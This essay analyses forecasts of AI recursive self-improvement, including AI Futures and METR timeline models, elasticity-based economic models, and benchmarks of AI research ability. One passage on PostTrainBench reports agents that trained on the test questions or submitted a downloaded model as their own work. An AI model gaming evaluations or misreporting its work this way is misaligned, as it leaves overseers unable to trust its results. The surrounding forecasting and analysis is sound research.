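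Suppose research effort rises in step with the quality of the software, and the first doubling takes six months. If *r* is 2, each doubling needs about 1.4 times as much research as the previous one, but the researchers now work twice as fast, so it takes about 71 per cent as long. Five doublings take 17 months, and an endless series would take less than 21 months. If *r* is 0.8, each doubling needs almost 2.4 times as much research as the previous one, so it takes 19 per cent longer even at twice the speed, and five doublings take 44 months.

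Nobody can measure *r* directly for research that AI does alone, so forecasters infer it. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that the world would have done about ten years' worth of research, at the 2025 rate, by the time AI matched a median researcher at a leading company. They then asked how many more years people would need to build an AI as good as the best researcher, whom they took to be worth about five times as much as the median one. Five more years implies an *r* of about 4, and ten more years implies 2.3. Davidson's best guess in 2022 was 2. All of these are above one, but changing the guess for that single step from five years to ten nearly halves *r*.

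Davidson and Houlden examined the speed and size of such an explosion in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), they relied mainly on trends in how much less compute AI needs to reach the same performance, then raised their estimate of *r* because better algorithms also let a company reach higher performance with the same compute. They expressed all improvements as increases in the number of parallel workers. The AI Futures team, which includes Kokotajlo and Lifland, prefers to measure the quality of research taste because it expects better judgement to drive any explosion.

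Both kinds of estimate need to allow for delays. Eth and Davidson consider two objections to their loop: researchers may need fast-growing computing power to discover better algorithms, and the time it takes to train new systems may slow progress. The second applies even if ideas are plentiful, because most new algorithms don't improve an AI's research ability until the company has trained a model with them.

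### What the AI Futures team changed

By December 2025, the AI Futures team had replaced its forecasting models with a single one that gave much later dates. With Lifland's median settings, the forecast for the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031.

About two of those five years came from lowering the estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. The old model did not account for software improvements getting harder to find, and it contained a bug that inflated the early speed-ups. Slower projected growth in compute and staff added about a year, and so did treating experiment compute as a separate input. Revised settings accounted for the rest. Lambert could fairly cite this as support, since the forecasters moved their date years later when they modelled frictions more carefully.

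The new model has three stages. AI first automates coding, then matches the best people's research taste, and finally improves itself without needing human researchers. For the last stage, the team asks whether better taste alone would make each doubling of research speed come faster than the one before. In the median case, each doubling would instead take 20 per cent longer. The doublings got faster in 38 per cent of simulations, and 17 per cent of simulations were at least as aggressive as the original *AI 2027* settings.

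Growing compute can still keep the process going when taste alone is not enough. Lifland put the chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year at 30 per cent, and within three years at 60 per cent. He set both figures higher than the model's output, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips and because laboratories might switch to research that needs less compute.

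METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures model. If compute and algorithms keep improving at current rates, the METR model's median date for automating more than 99 per cent of AI research is late 2032. In most simulations, research output is 300 to 3,000 times as high by 2035. These results don't require complete automation of coding or superhuman taste, the two developments behind the AI Futures team's fastest scenarios.

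The team's forecasts moved earlier again during 2026. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. By the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo had moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder, a slightly weaker milestone than the superhuman coder, is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

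The next revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), came on 16 August. It switched to relying mainly on how much AI speeds up programmers, because nobody could say what METR time horizon full coding automation would require. In the simple version, Kokotajlo guessed that AI already made coders twice as fast, that the speed-up factor minus one was doubling every five months, and that full automation would correspond to a factor of 20. The doubling quantity therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and points to spring 2028.

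The same update made very fast takeoffs less likely. The team now simulated the training runs needed to benefit from new algorithms, which it had previously left out. Brendan Halstead also worried about bottlenecks that nobody had thought to include, so in a quarter of his simulations he required at least six months between the automated coder and an AI that matches top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the world was by then moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the pace of *AI 2027*.

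### What forecasters expected of 2026

Even forecasters who took an intelligence explosion seriously expected AI to speed up research only modestly in 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

His reasoning in the spring explains why the number was so low. Anthropic's researchers had told the company that its Mythos model made them about four times as productive. Greenblatt thought the true gain in labour productivity was around 1.6 times. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that this would speed up overall progress only about 1.2 times, because research also needs compute. With Kokotajlo's settings, the AI Futures model put a takeoff about two years after that point.

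In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt wrote that a genuine fourfold productivity gain would radically shorten his timelines, and he complained that Anthropic had published almost nothing about what the figure meant. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he gave the company's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 about a 6 per cent chance.

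When METR set up its pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, it expected that if trends held, agents might in under a decade match human researchers at difficult projects lasting months. It also pointed to economic models in which automation would then compress many years of progress into months. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team did not expect to find substantial acceleration when it began assessing Anthropic. He adds that about six weeks earlier, the report accompanying Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

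When METR then found that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled, the AI Futures team attributed a 1.7-fold acceleration to AI. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the team's model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of an effect that large by November. If METR is right, these forecasters overestimated the bottlenecks at the current stage of automation. That error doesn't show whether the much larger multipliers at later stages are right.

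### Cotra's extrapolation and the November dates

The day after the assessment came out, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the doubling could soon lead to further speedups. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted version. Because labour is only one input to progress, she estimated that AI must be speeding up researchers about tenfold to produce the doubling. If better models speed them up further, they will produce the next models sooner, and those models will speed them up again. A naive extrapolation of this compounding leads to superintelligence within a year.

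Cotra says that date holds only "if acceleration compounds", and she calls her estimate of the labour uplift very uncertain. She also points out that faster research uses up the easy discoveries faster. Anthropic can't hire people quickly enough to make up for this, so AI has to add more and more labour to keep progress at twice its old pace.

A company that has sustained a doubled pace for months must have had a growing supply of AI labour, which fits her account. But if that growth slowed, the pace would fall back even though the models were still improving. A doubling also doesn't imply a second doubling. If the pace stayed at twice the old rate, a year would bring two years' worth of progress. The extrapolation reaches superintelligence so soon only because it is based on a rate that keeps climbing.

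Four days later, the AI Futures team published new forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). They all thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would match or beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given the superhuman researcher only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029.

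The team estimated these dates in several ways. Extending recent growth in research taste in a straight line gave July or September 2027, depending on how the team treated uncertainty. Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI carries out pointed to late 2027, and its employees' reports of their own speed-up pointed to mid-2028. The team also kept only the simulations from its full model in which AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast. These gave a median of February 2027, but the median moved later when the team also required the speed-up in May to be only 1.2 times.

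The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks because most of them rely on Anthropic's own data or METR's estimate from it. The February date is also questionable because the team selected simulations from a model that had given present conditions almost no chance of occurring, so the selected simulations tend to have unusually aggressive settings. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet know why the model went wrong. If the cause is something that speeds up current work but won't keep growing, such as unusually strong help with coding, those settings will overstate future progress.

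Dwarkesh Patel, whose interviews Lambert had drawn on in September, also shortened his forecast. Earlier in the year, he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. By 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI to equal the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Two weeks later he brought together Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Ege Erdil. According to Patel's summary in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Kokotajlo gave more than a 50 per cent chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Erdil gave about 20 per cent. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040, but both thought the gap between their probabilities was too small to change how urgently the world should prepare.

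### A delay or a barrier

These models suggest, in reply to Lambert, that friction delays an explosion but prevents it only if the friction grows as AI improves. In the earlier illustration, each AI model made research one and a half times as fast, and the total time never exceeded 36 months. Now suppose that friction destroys 30 per cent of every gain, so each AI model makes research only 1.35 times as fast. Although the loop is lossy in every generation, the total time still never exceeds about 46 months, so the explosion comes about ten months later.

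Lambert's argument needs a stronger loss, such as the one that halves each successive gain and leaves research at about 2.4 times its original pace. He gives reasons to expect friction, but he would also have to show that it grows at least as fast as the models improve.

If each round of improvement includes a wait of fixed length, capabilities can't go to infinity in finite time, so there is no explosion in the strict sense, but progress can still be fast. Suppose the first round consists of nine months of research and three months of training, and each new generation makes research one and a half times as fast while training time stays the same. The rounds last 12, 9 and 7 months and approach three months without ever going below it. A company that produced such a generation every three months would increase its research speed fivefold in a year, which most people would call a fast takeoff.

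The reply to Lambert is also too strong, because a constant loss can keep a loop from accelerating if its gains only slightly exceed the growing difficulty of research. Suppose each improvement takes 1.4 times as much research to find as the last. If each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, the rounds get shorter. A 30 per cent loss cuts that 50 per cent gain to 35 per cent, which is too little to keep up, so the rounds get longer. The same loss would cause only a short delay in a loop with larger gains. In the AI Futures team's median case of December 2025, taste alone was already too weak to make the doublings accelerate, so modest frictions could matter a great deal.

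The date of full automation and the likelihood of an explosion are separate questions for Davidson. METR's findings made him only moderately more inclined to expect an explosion. He judges the likelihood by asking whether a more capable model adds enough research labour, and that labour adds enough further capability, for self-improvement to speed up with compute held fixed.

*AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) estimates the delay caused by the friction that Lambert considers most important, the gap between a good score and a useful result. It adapts the AI Futures model by splitting research taste into two skills. The first is judging whether a small experiment will work at full size, which AI can practise because the results come back quickly. The second is judging whether a better score means a better model in real use, and the adapted model assumes that AI still improves at this, but only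 a sixth as fast. This delays the arrival of AI that matches top experts by twenty months, from June 2027 to February 2029.

The step from AI research to other fields is more likely to be a barrier. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that the AI Futures model treats this step as one more research milestone, while many sceptics think it depends on data from outside AI. METR's assessment covers only the automation of AI research, so it isn't evidence against the sceptics' view. A laboratory with superhuman researchers might still have to wait for hospitals, factories and law firms to use its models and find out where they fail. Extra researchers can't make a patient recover or a lawsuit end sooner, though they might find ways to learn more from each case.

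## Economic models that can express both views

Lambert and the fast-takeoff forecasters disagree mainly about quantities, such as how much a better model adds to research and how fast good ideas become scarce. A third position is that the outcome is uncertain until someone measures those quantities. On this view, AI already feeds back into AI research, and whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how strong that feedback is.

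Eliezer Yudkowsky asked about that strength in 2013, when he wrote about the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much better a mind an AI can build with the thinking it already has (cited in Cunningham, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) looked for measurable conditions under which capability could grow without bound in finite time, and for conditions that would rule this out. The most detailed treatment is *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham and colleagues, 15 September 2026), which starts from a model of ordinary research and adds one link at a time.

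### Why steady progress takes more and more research

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model in which yearly progress depends on the amount of research labour and on how far the technology has already come. For AI, the technology is algorithmic efficiency. If *L* is research labour and *A* is algorithmic efficiency, then

yearly improvement = *L*ᵃ × *A*ᵇ

The exponent *b* is an elasticity. If *b* is 0.7, a 1 per cent rise in efficiency raises the yearly improvement by 0.7 per cent, with labour unchanged. Past progress can make the next step easier, because researchers have better tools, or harder, because they have used up the obvious ideas. The value of *b* reflects the balance between these two effects.

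With a constant amount of labour, the percentage growth rate of algorithmic efficiency rises only if *b* is above one. Suppose algorithms have become ten times as efficient and *b* is 0.7. A year's improvement is then about five times as large as it used to be, but it is added to a base ten times as large, so the percentage growth rate is about half what it was.

In other industries, *b* is well below one. Nicholas Bloom and three other economists compared research effort with results in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Chipmakers kept doubling the density of their chips about every two years, but each doubling came to need more than eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research effort rose and research productivity fell across a range of industries, products and firms, according to Sunehag's summary of the study in *From Grind to Grasp* (2026). Cunningham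 and colleagues add that studies of software and AI algorithms don't find a *b* above one either. Without another source of feedback, steady progress therefore needs an ever larger research effort.

This doesn't prevent progress from speeding up. Sunehag, who works at Google DeepMind, points out that progress can accelerate in calendar time while each comparable advance takes more total work, if the supply of work grows even faster. AI could supply that work, with each improvement using more machine computation and less human effort. Sunehag wouldn't call that RSI, because his definition requires each system to make comparable improvements with less work than its predecessor. The condition Cunningham and colleagues derive is easier to meet because it counts the extra labour AI brings.

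### The loop from algorithms to models and back

In the next model, AI does some of the research. Better algorithms produce a more capable AI from the same training compute, and that AI helps to find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call this the core feedback loop and calculate its strength by multiplying the elasticities along it. If 1 per cent more efficiency makes the AI 2 per cent more capable, and 1 per cent more capability raises the yearly improvement by 0.3 per cent, the loop has a strength of 0.6. Adding a *b* of 0.5 gives a total elasticity of 1.1.

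With staff and chips held fixed, AI progress accelerates on its own when the total elasticity, e, is above one. If efficiency rises tenfold, its growth rate is multiplied by 10^(e − 1). The table shows three cases in which efficiency initially triples every year.

| Total elasticity | Growth rate after a tenfold gain | Time for the first tenfold gain | Time for the second | Time for the third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
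| 0.7 | About half | 3 years | 6 years | 12 years |
| 1.0 | Unchanged | 2.1 years | 2.1 years | 2.1 years |
| 1.3 | About double | 18 months | 9 months | 4.5 months |

In the last case, an endless series of tenfold gains would take only about three years. This would be an intelligence explosion in the strict sense, but the equations leave out the time it takes to train each new model. Toby Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that capability can't go to infinity in finite time unless the time each cycle of improvement takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. He also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite in finite time. If the total elasticity is above one but each new model takes months to train, this kind of growth is more realistic.

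The loop can matter even when the total is below one, because companies keep adding staff and chips, and the loop multiplies what those additions achieve. Suppose *b* is 0.5 and the core loop has a strength of 0.25, half of what it needs to bring the total to one. Each gain from new staff or chips then produces a further gain half its size through the loop, then one a quarter its size, then an eighth, and the sum approaches twice the original gain. Progress eventually settles at twice the speed that the same growth in staff and chips would produce without AI's help, which is still far from a runaway.

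### Lambert's three conditions in the model

In his Interconnects essay, Lambert wrote that a loop can run away only if it is closed, each generation brings a bigger improvement than the last, and the loop doesn't lose efficiency as it runs. In the economic model, whether these conditions hold depends on elasticities.

Progress can accelerate in this model without a closed loop, even if people remain among the researchers throughout and their number doesn't grow. But if some part of research needs people and AI can't replace them there, they limit progress, because improvements in AI then add less and less to the speed of research. The useful question is how much research still speeds up when AI improves and the staff doesn't grow.

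Lambert's condition about bigger improvements comes close to requiring a total elasticity above one, but it is worded too loosely. With a total elasticity of 0.7, a tenfold gain in efficiency makes yearly improvements five times as large, which meets his condition, but the growth rate halves. Lambert would have to compare percentage gains to rule out a loop that is fizzling out.

The condition about efficiency covers two kinds of loss. If friction always removes 30 per cent of what the loop returns, the elasticity is lower but stays constant. In the earlier example, the strength of the core loop would fall from 0.6 to 0.42 and the total from 1.1 to 0.92. That is enough to prevent acceleration, though a stronger loop could still accelerate despite the same loss. A loss that grows as models improve is more damaging, because the elasticity keeps falling. If that loss grows large enough and *b*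 is below one, any loop whose strength depends on AI's help stops accelerating.

Self-improvement is lossy if the total elasticity never reaches one or soon drops below it. A fast takeoff requires the elasticity to stay above one for a long time. The equations allow both outcomes, so settling the argument requires data.

### Why an acceleration can stop

Elasticities need not stay constant. Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely that AI will help with some parts of model training more than others, which could produce what they call growth spurts. Suppose training depends on two processes and AI improves only one of them. If the compute costs of the two add up, overall efficiency is given by

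1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂

where *A*₁ is the efficiency of the process that AI can't improve and *A*₂ that of the process it can. Say that each costs one unit of compute at the start. When AI has made its own process ten times as efficient, the total cost has fallen from 2 units to 1.1. After a hundredfold improvement it is 1.01. Overall efficiency has still not quite doubled, and further work on the same process can never take it past that limit.

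This is Amdahl's law again, applied to parts of an algorithm instead of parts of a project. At first, a 1 per cent gain in the improving process raises overall efficiency by 0.5 per cent. After the hundredfold improvement, the same gain raises it by only about 0.01 per cent. The total elasticity could start above one and fall far below it, even though the agents remain as good at their part of the work.

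A spurt can also end because an algorithm approaches a natural ceiling. If kernels run at 50 per cent of their maximum possible efficiency, agents can at most double it. Lambert's October forecast describes this kind of spurt, with agents bringing the whole system close to the chips' limits within a few years. Other algorithms have already improved by orders of magnitude, and nobody knows how much further they can improve.

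Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results take few resources to check, for example in making finished models run more efficiently, and to help less with new architectures. But if agents take over architecture research within two to three years, as Lambert now thinks reasonable, that research could speed up too, and one spurt of progress could lead into another.

The investment firm Paradigm has turned these models into a web game and an explorer that let visitors change the parameters. Paradigm's *RSI Simulator* argues that AI could accelerate on its own for a while and then stop long before it reaches the physical limits of intelligence, and that this is likely if compute remains a bottleneck. Paradigm chose the game's numbers for teaching, so the game shows what the equations allow and is not a forecast.

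Lambert could be wrong even if the acceleration were temporary. The physical limits of intelligence may be far above human ability, so a spurt that ended well short of them could still produce superhuman AI. The equations also don't specify where the best human researcher's ability falls. Lambert is right only if every spurt is short or small, because a single spurt that lasted long enough could produce a fast takeoff.

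### "Linear" and "exponential" depend on the scale

Measuring the loop requires choosing a unit for capability. That choice affects Lambert's forecast that progress will look more linear than exponential, because exponential gains in efficiency can appear as a straight line on a capability index. In Epoch AI's data, each tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 points to a model's ECI score. If better algorithms count the same as more compute, tripling efficiency every year adds about seven points a year.

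Time horizons raise the same problem. If the horizon doubles at regular intervals, it curves steeply upwards when plotted in hours but forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale. One person may therefore call progress linear and another call it exponential because they are looking at different charts of the same data.

Cunningham and colleagues define capability as the exponential of the ECI score, which turns steady gains in points into exponential growth. A different definition would change each elasticity but not their product around the loop, because a definition that makes capability respond more to algorithms also makes research respond less to capability. The choice of scale therefore doesn't affect whether progress can sustain its own acceleration. Self-sustaining acceleration would appear on the ECI as a line that bends upwards even when training compute and other outside inputs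 stay constant. Lambert's forecast would be easier to test as a prediction that the line will stay straight.

The line has bent upwards. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models seemed to be the cause. These results count against describing past progress as a straight line, even on scales where steady exponential progress would be straight. They don't show that AI caused the acceleration, since companies were also training with more compute and had found a new method.

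A statistical model sets the distance between points on the ECI, so a one-point gain near the top may not represent the same practical improvement as one near the bottom. Scores also depend on which tests an index includes. Todd couldn't get a clear explanation of why Anthropic's index and Epoch's differ, but his best guess is that Anthropic's contains more agentic and coding tasks, while progress in mathematics drives more of Epoch's at the high end. He would watch Anthropic's version most closely, because he thinks agentic coding matters more for starting a feedback loop.

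### Fifteen per cent needed, nine per cent estimated

To put numbers into the model, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and experiment compute into a single quantity, research effort. They can then write the condition for self-sustaining acceleration as a product of three terms:

return to research × rise in research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of log efficiency > 1

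The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. The calculation uses an estimate that pretraining algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Staff at frontier companies has grown two- to threefold a year, and the stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so the calculation assumes that research effort has also tripled each year. This gives a return of one, which means steady progress has required research effort to grow as fast as efficiency.

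The last term comes from Epoch AI's data on training compute and ECI scores. Scores rise by about 15 points for each tenfold increase in compute, which is a slope of about 6.5 points per unit of the natural logarithm of compute. With these two values, the middle term has to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra ECI point must raise research effort by more than about 15 per cent.

The threshold lies there because a tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points to the ECI. Research effort has to grow as fast as efficiency to keep progress steady, so those 15 points must raise effort tenfold, or roughly 15 per cent per point, continuously compounded. If they raise it by more, progress accelerates without any new staff or chips. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made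 its research 15 per cent more productive.

There is almost no direct evidence on the middle term, so the estimate of 9 per cent is a rough calculation from two models and a survey. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. By April 2026, Anthropic's technical staff reported a fourfold gain. If productivity quadruples over 16 points, it rises by about 9 per cent with each point.

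On these figures, the loop had a little under 60 per cent of the strength it needed to reach the threshold. A loop of that strength can still more than double the pace of algorithmic progress in the long run, as long as staff and compute keep growing. METR's finding in November that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled therefore doesn't refute the September calibration, since it is compatible with a loop on either side of the threshold.

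### How fragile the two numbers are

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and other surveys give lower numbers. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers in May, and their median estimates were that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 and their speed by 3. Over 16 points, a doubling in value would mean a gain of about 4 per cent a point and a tripling in speed about 7 per cent, so using speed instead of value nearly doubles the result.

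These surveys measure labour uplift, while the condition concerns total research effort, which also includes compute. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, a fourfold labour uplift only doubles research effort, and the 9 per cent figure falls to about 4 per cent. The calculation also mixes models, since the fourfold figure came from staff using Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16-point gap is between two other models.

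The 9 per cent could also be too low because it averages the whole period since early 2025, and the newest models may add much more per point than earlier ones did. Cunningham and colleagues expect research to be responding more strongly to gains in capability. In November, Cotra mentioned informal reports from Anthropic staff of a roughly twelvefold uplift with internal models. The rise from fourfold to twelvefold would be at least 15 per cent a point if the models gained no more than about seven ECI points in between. Both uplift figures are self-reports of labour uplift, so they have the same faults as the earlier surveys.

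The threshold is just as uncertain as the estimate. Algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year according to another calculation, which covers the whole process of building a model and not only pretraining. If research effort still tripled each year, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, below the estimate of 9 per cent. But research effort may be growing faster too. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort grew tenfold a year and efficiency only threefold, the threshold would rise to about 32 per cent. The slope of 6.5 also depends on the assumption that better algorithms raise capability in the same way as more compute, although there is evidence that many algorithmic gains appear mainly in large training runs.

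So the calibration can't show which side of the threshold AI research is on. It is more useful for identifying the measurements that would settle the question. In a note published by METR, two of its authors call it "very loose" and a first draft. They list several ways an acceleration might fade, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. The paper's figures are still those of 15 September and don't reflect METR's November assessment.

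Companies hold much of the missing data. Cunningham and colleagues would most like to know how fast algorithms improve inside the laboratories, how research spending is split among people, data, experiments and AI agents, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. For the November assessment, Anthropic showed METR internal figures on pretraining, reinforcement learning and training compute. But according to METR, the company redacted a majority of the evidence that most informed the assessment's conclusions, with the aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". So the numbers needed for a better calibration may exist, but in a form outsiders can't use.

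### When better models pay for more chips

The calibration leaves out one source of feedback. A better model brings in more revenue, which buys chips and data for the next one. Cunningham and colleagues add the strength of this loop to that of the core loop, so the two together can push AI progress past the threshold when neither could alone. They left the revenue loop out of the calibration partly because they expect it to work more slowly.

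The revenue loop could also be strong enough by itself. A tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 ECI points. If each extra point raised a company's training budget by about 15 per cent, the larger budget would pay for another tenfold increase. This assumes that the number of working chips grows in proportion to spending and that extra demand doesn't make chips more expensive.

AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, although some companies, notably Anthropic, have grown at a different rate. Budgets could grow as fast as revenue if revenue paid for everything, but investors still provide most of the money. Investors who expect future profits can pay for chips years before a model earns anything, and if they lose confidence, they can cut the budget while the models are still improving. Construction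 can also fail for other reasons, such as local opposition, which led to the cancellation of at least twenty American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

The same loop can run through the whole economy, with AI raising output and the extra output paying for more AI. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, published in World Commerce Review, calculates that explosive growth could begin once AI has automated 13 per cent of tasks. The threshold is this low because the model doesn't let tasks that only people can do hold back the rest. If such tasks do become bottlenecks, each additional AI worker adds less and AI-driven growth trails off. The article treats these bottlenecks as important, but shows that fast enough automation of new tasks could offset them.

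So far, companies report little sign of this wider loop. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years. An AI company's revenue can grow much faster than that, so for now the loop inside the industry matters more than the one through GDP.

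### A reproduction number for AI research

Another model of the same feedback leads to almost the same threshold. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a reproduction number for improvements, which works much like the reproduction number of an epidemic:

R = *χ* × *a* / *σ*

Here *a* is the boost that a more capable AI could give to research, *χ* is the fraction of that boost that survives testing, review and training to reach the next model, and *σ* is the rate at which research gets harder. A small improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle if R is above one, but its effect dies away if R is below one.

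Here, *χ* represents Lambert's losses. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, *a* is 3, *σ* starts at 2 and half of the potential gain gets through, so R starts at 0.75. As more of AI's work gets through the development process, R rises slightly above one. Growing research difficulty then brings R back below one well before AI reaches human level. Even this weak and temporary feedback shortens the time to superintelligence from 96 years to about 25.

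In a scenario where *a* is only 0.5, R never reaches one, but superintelligence still arrives 22 years earlier than without feedback. With *a* at 15, AI goes from human level to superintelligence in less than six months. Burtsev chose these values to show the range of possible behaviour, and nobody has measured them, so the dates are not forecasts. The first scenario does show that a lossy loop can change the future a great deal without running away.

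Burtsev's model also includes the delay before an improvement helps with further research. The benefit of a better model can't compound faster than a company can build successors, however many agents it runs. If R is 2 and the delay is half a year, a small lead can at most double every six months. When R is just above one, the lead grows far more slowly, so a company could pass that threshold without noticing. A company with R below one could also progress very fast just by hiring people and buying chips. Researchers would have to follow several development cycles to tell these cases apart, checking whether gains in AI's research ability had become more effective at producing further gains.

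The model also allows for more than one laboratory, unlike the September calibration. Suppose one unit of improvement at either of two companies later produces 0.7 units at the same company and 0.4 at the other, which benefits through published papers, shared software or staff who change jobs. Each company's own loop returns less than one unit, but each unit of improvement leads to 1.1 units across the industry, so progress amplifies itself. An estimate based only on Anthropic's models and staff would miss whatever part of the loop runs through its competitors.

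## Can AI do the parts of research that are hard to score?

The strength of the feedback loop depends on how much a better model helps with research. If Lambert is right about his first friction, that help is limited mostly to work that can be scored. Evidence since March has weakened his claim about choosing experiments more than his claim about choosing goals.

### A better score and a better model

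Karpathy's autoresearch is almost pure hill-climbing. An agent gets a small language model and one file of training code. It edits the file, trains the model for five minutes and measures the test loss. If the loss has fallen, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it discards the edit and tries another. Karpathy left the system running for about two days in March 2026, and it found about twenty changes that helped. The changes also worked on a larger model, cutting the time needed to reach GPT-2's level from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

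That is a useful gain on code that Karpathy had already tuned by hand. But he chose the metric, and the five-minute limit means the agent discards changes that help only in longer runs.

PostTrainBench (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a bigger job. An agent gets one high-end chip and ten hours to take a small model that has only been pretrained and raise its score on a particular test, such as competition mathematics. It may search the web, gather data and use any training method. In the first published results, the best agent averaged 23.2 per cent, while the versions post-trained by the models' makers averaged 51.1 per cent. On one test of using software tools, however, an agent brought a small Google model to 89 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for Google's own version.

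The last result fits Lambert's argument well. Google's version also had to hold a conversation, follow instructions and answer questions on any subject, whereas the agent's version only had to pass that one test. So beating Google on the test doesn't make the agent a better post-trainer. Some agents went further and trained on the test questions, or downloaded a finished model and submitted it as their own work.

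The average is a poor measure of the agents too, because ten hours on one chip is a tiny fraction of what the makers used. Those agents are also several generations old. Lambert expected the scores to rise quickly, so higher scores alone wouldn't prove him wrong. A harder version of the benchmark would test each finished model on everything at once, including skills the agent wasn't told to improve. If agents did well on that, his case would be much weaker.

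His third example, AutoML, is weaker evidence. In 2019 Li and Talwalkar compared a leading method for finding network designs with random search, and random search did at least as well on two standard tests. The quality of the results evidently depended mostly on the list of possible designs that people had drawn up, so we can infer little from AutoML's disappointing results in those years about agents that don't need such a list.

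OpenAI's newest model shows how much a model's scores can overstate its usefulness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. It is very good at producing answers that AI graders rate highly, yet most user feedback has been negative. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company had more work to do to make its models "nice to work with". This is one critic's reading of early reactions, and OpenAI may fix the problem in the next release. Still, a research agent with the same fault would run many experiments that answer the wrong question.

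Epoch AI's trend data show a similar pattern. The acceleration was mainly in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and laboratories have aimed their reinforcement learning. Of the four measures, only WeirdML showed no acceleration. It tests whether models can write machine learning code for unusual datasets without outside tools. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. But WeirdML is closer to AI research than a mathematics exam is, because it tests machine learning on unfamiliar problems.

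### Choosing the next experiment

In March, Lambert wrote that the final bottleneck is the intuition of the best few researchers. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured part of that intuition in *TasteVal*. They set eight open-ended AI research tasks and recruited 24 experts to provide a human standard. Each model tested designed experiments and drew the conclusions, but the same coding agent ran the experiments for every model, so no model could gain an advantage by writing better code.

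Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experiment compute as the best expert attempt on each task, meaning it needed less than half the compute to get equally far. The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. On that trend, it rose from less than a quarter of the best experts' efficiency to more than twice that of the experts in about ten months.

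This is the most direct evidence against Lambert's first friction. He treated choosing experiments as a human skill that would be hard to automate, but AI soon managed it on these tasks. The result also matters for the argument about compute, because a researcher who chooses better experiments needs fewer chips to make the same discovery.

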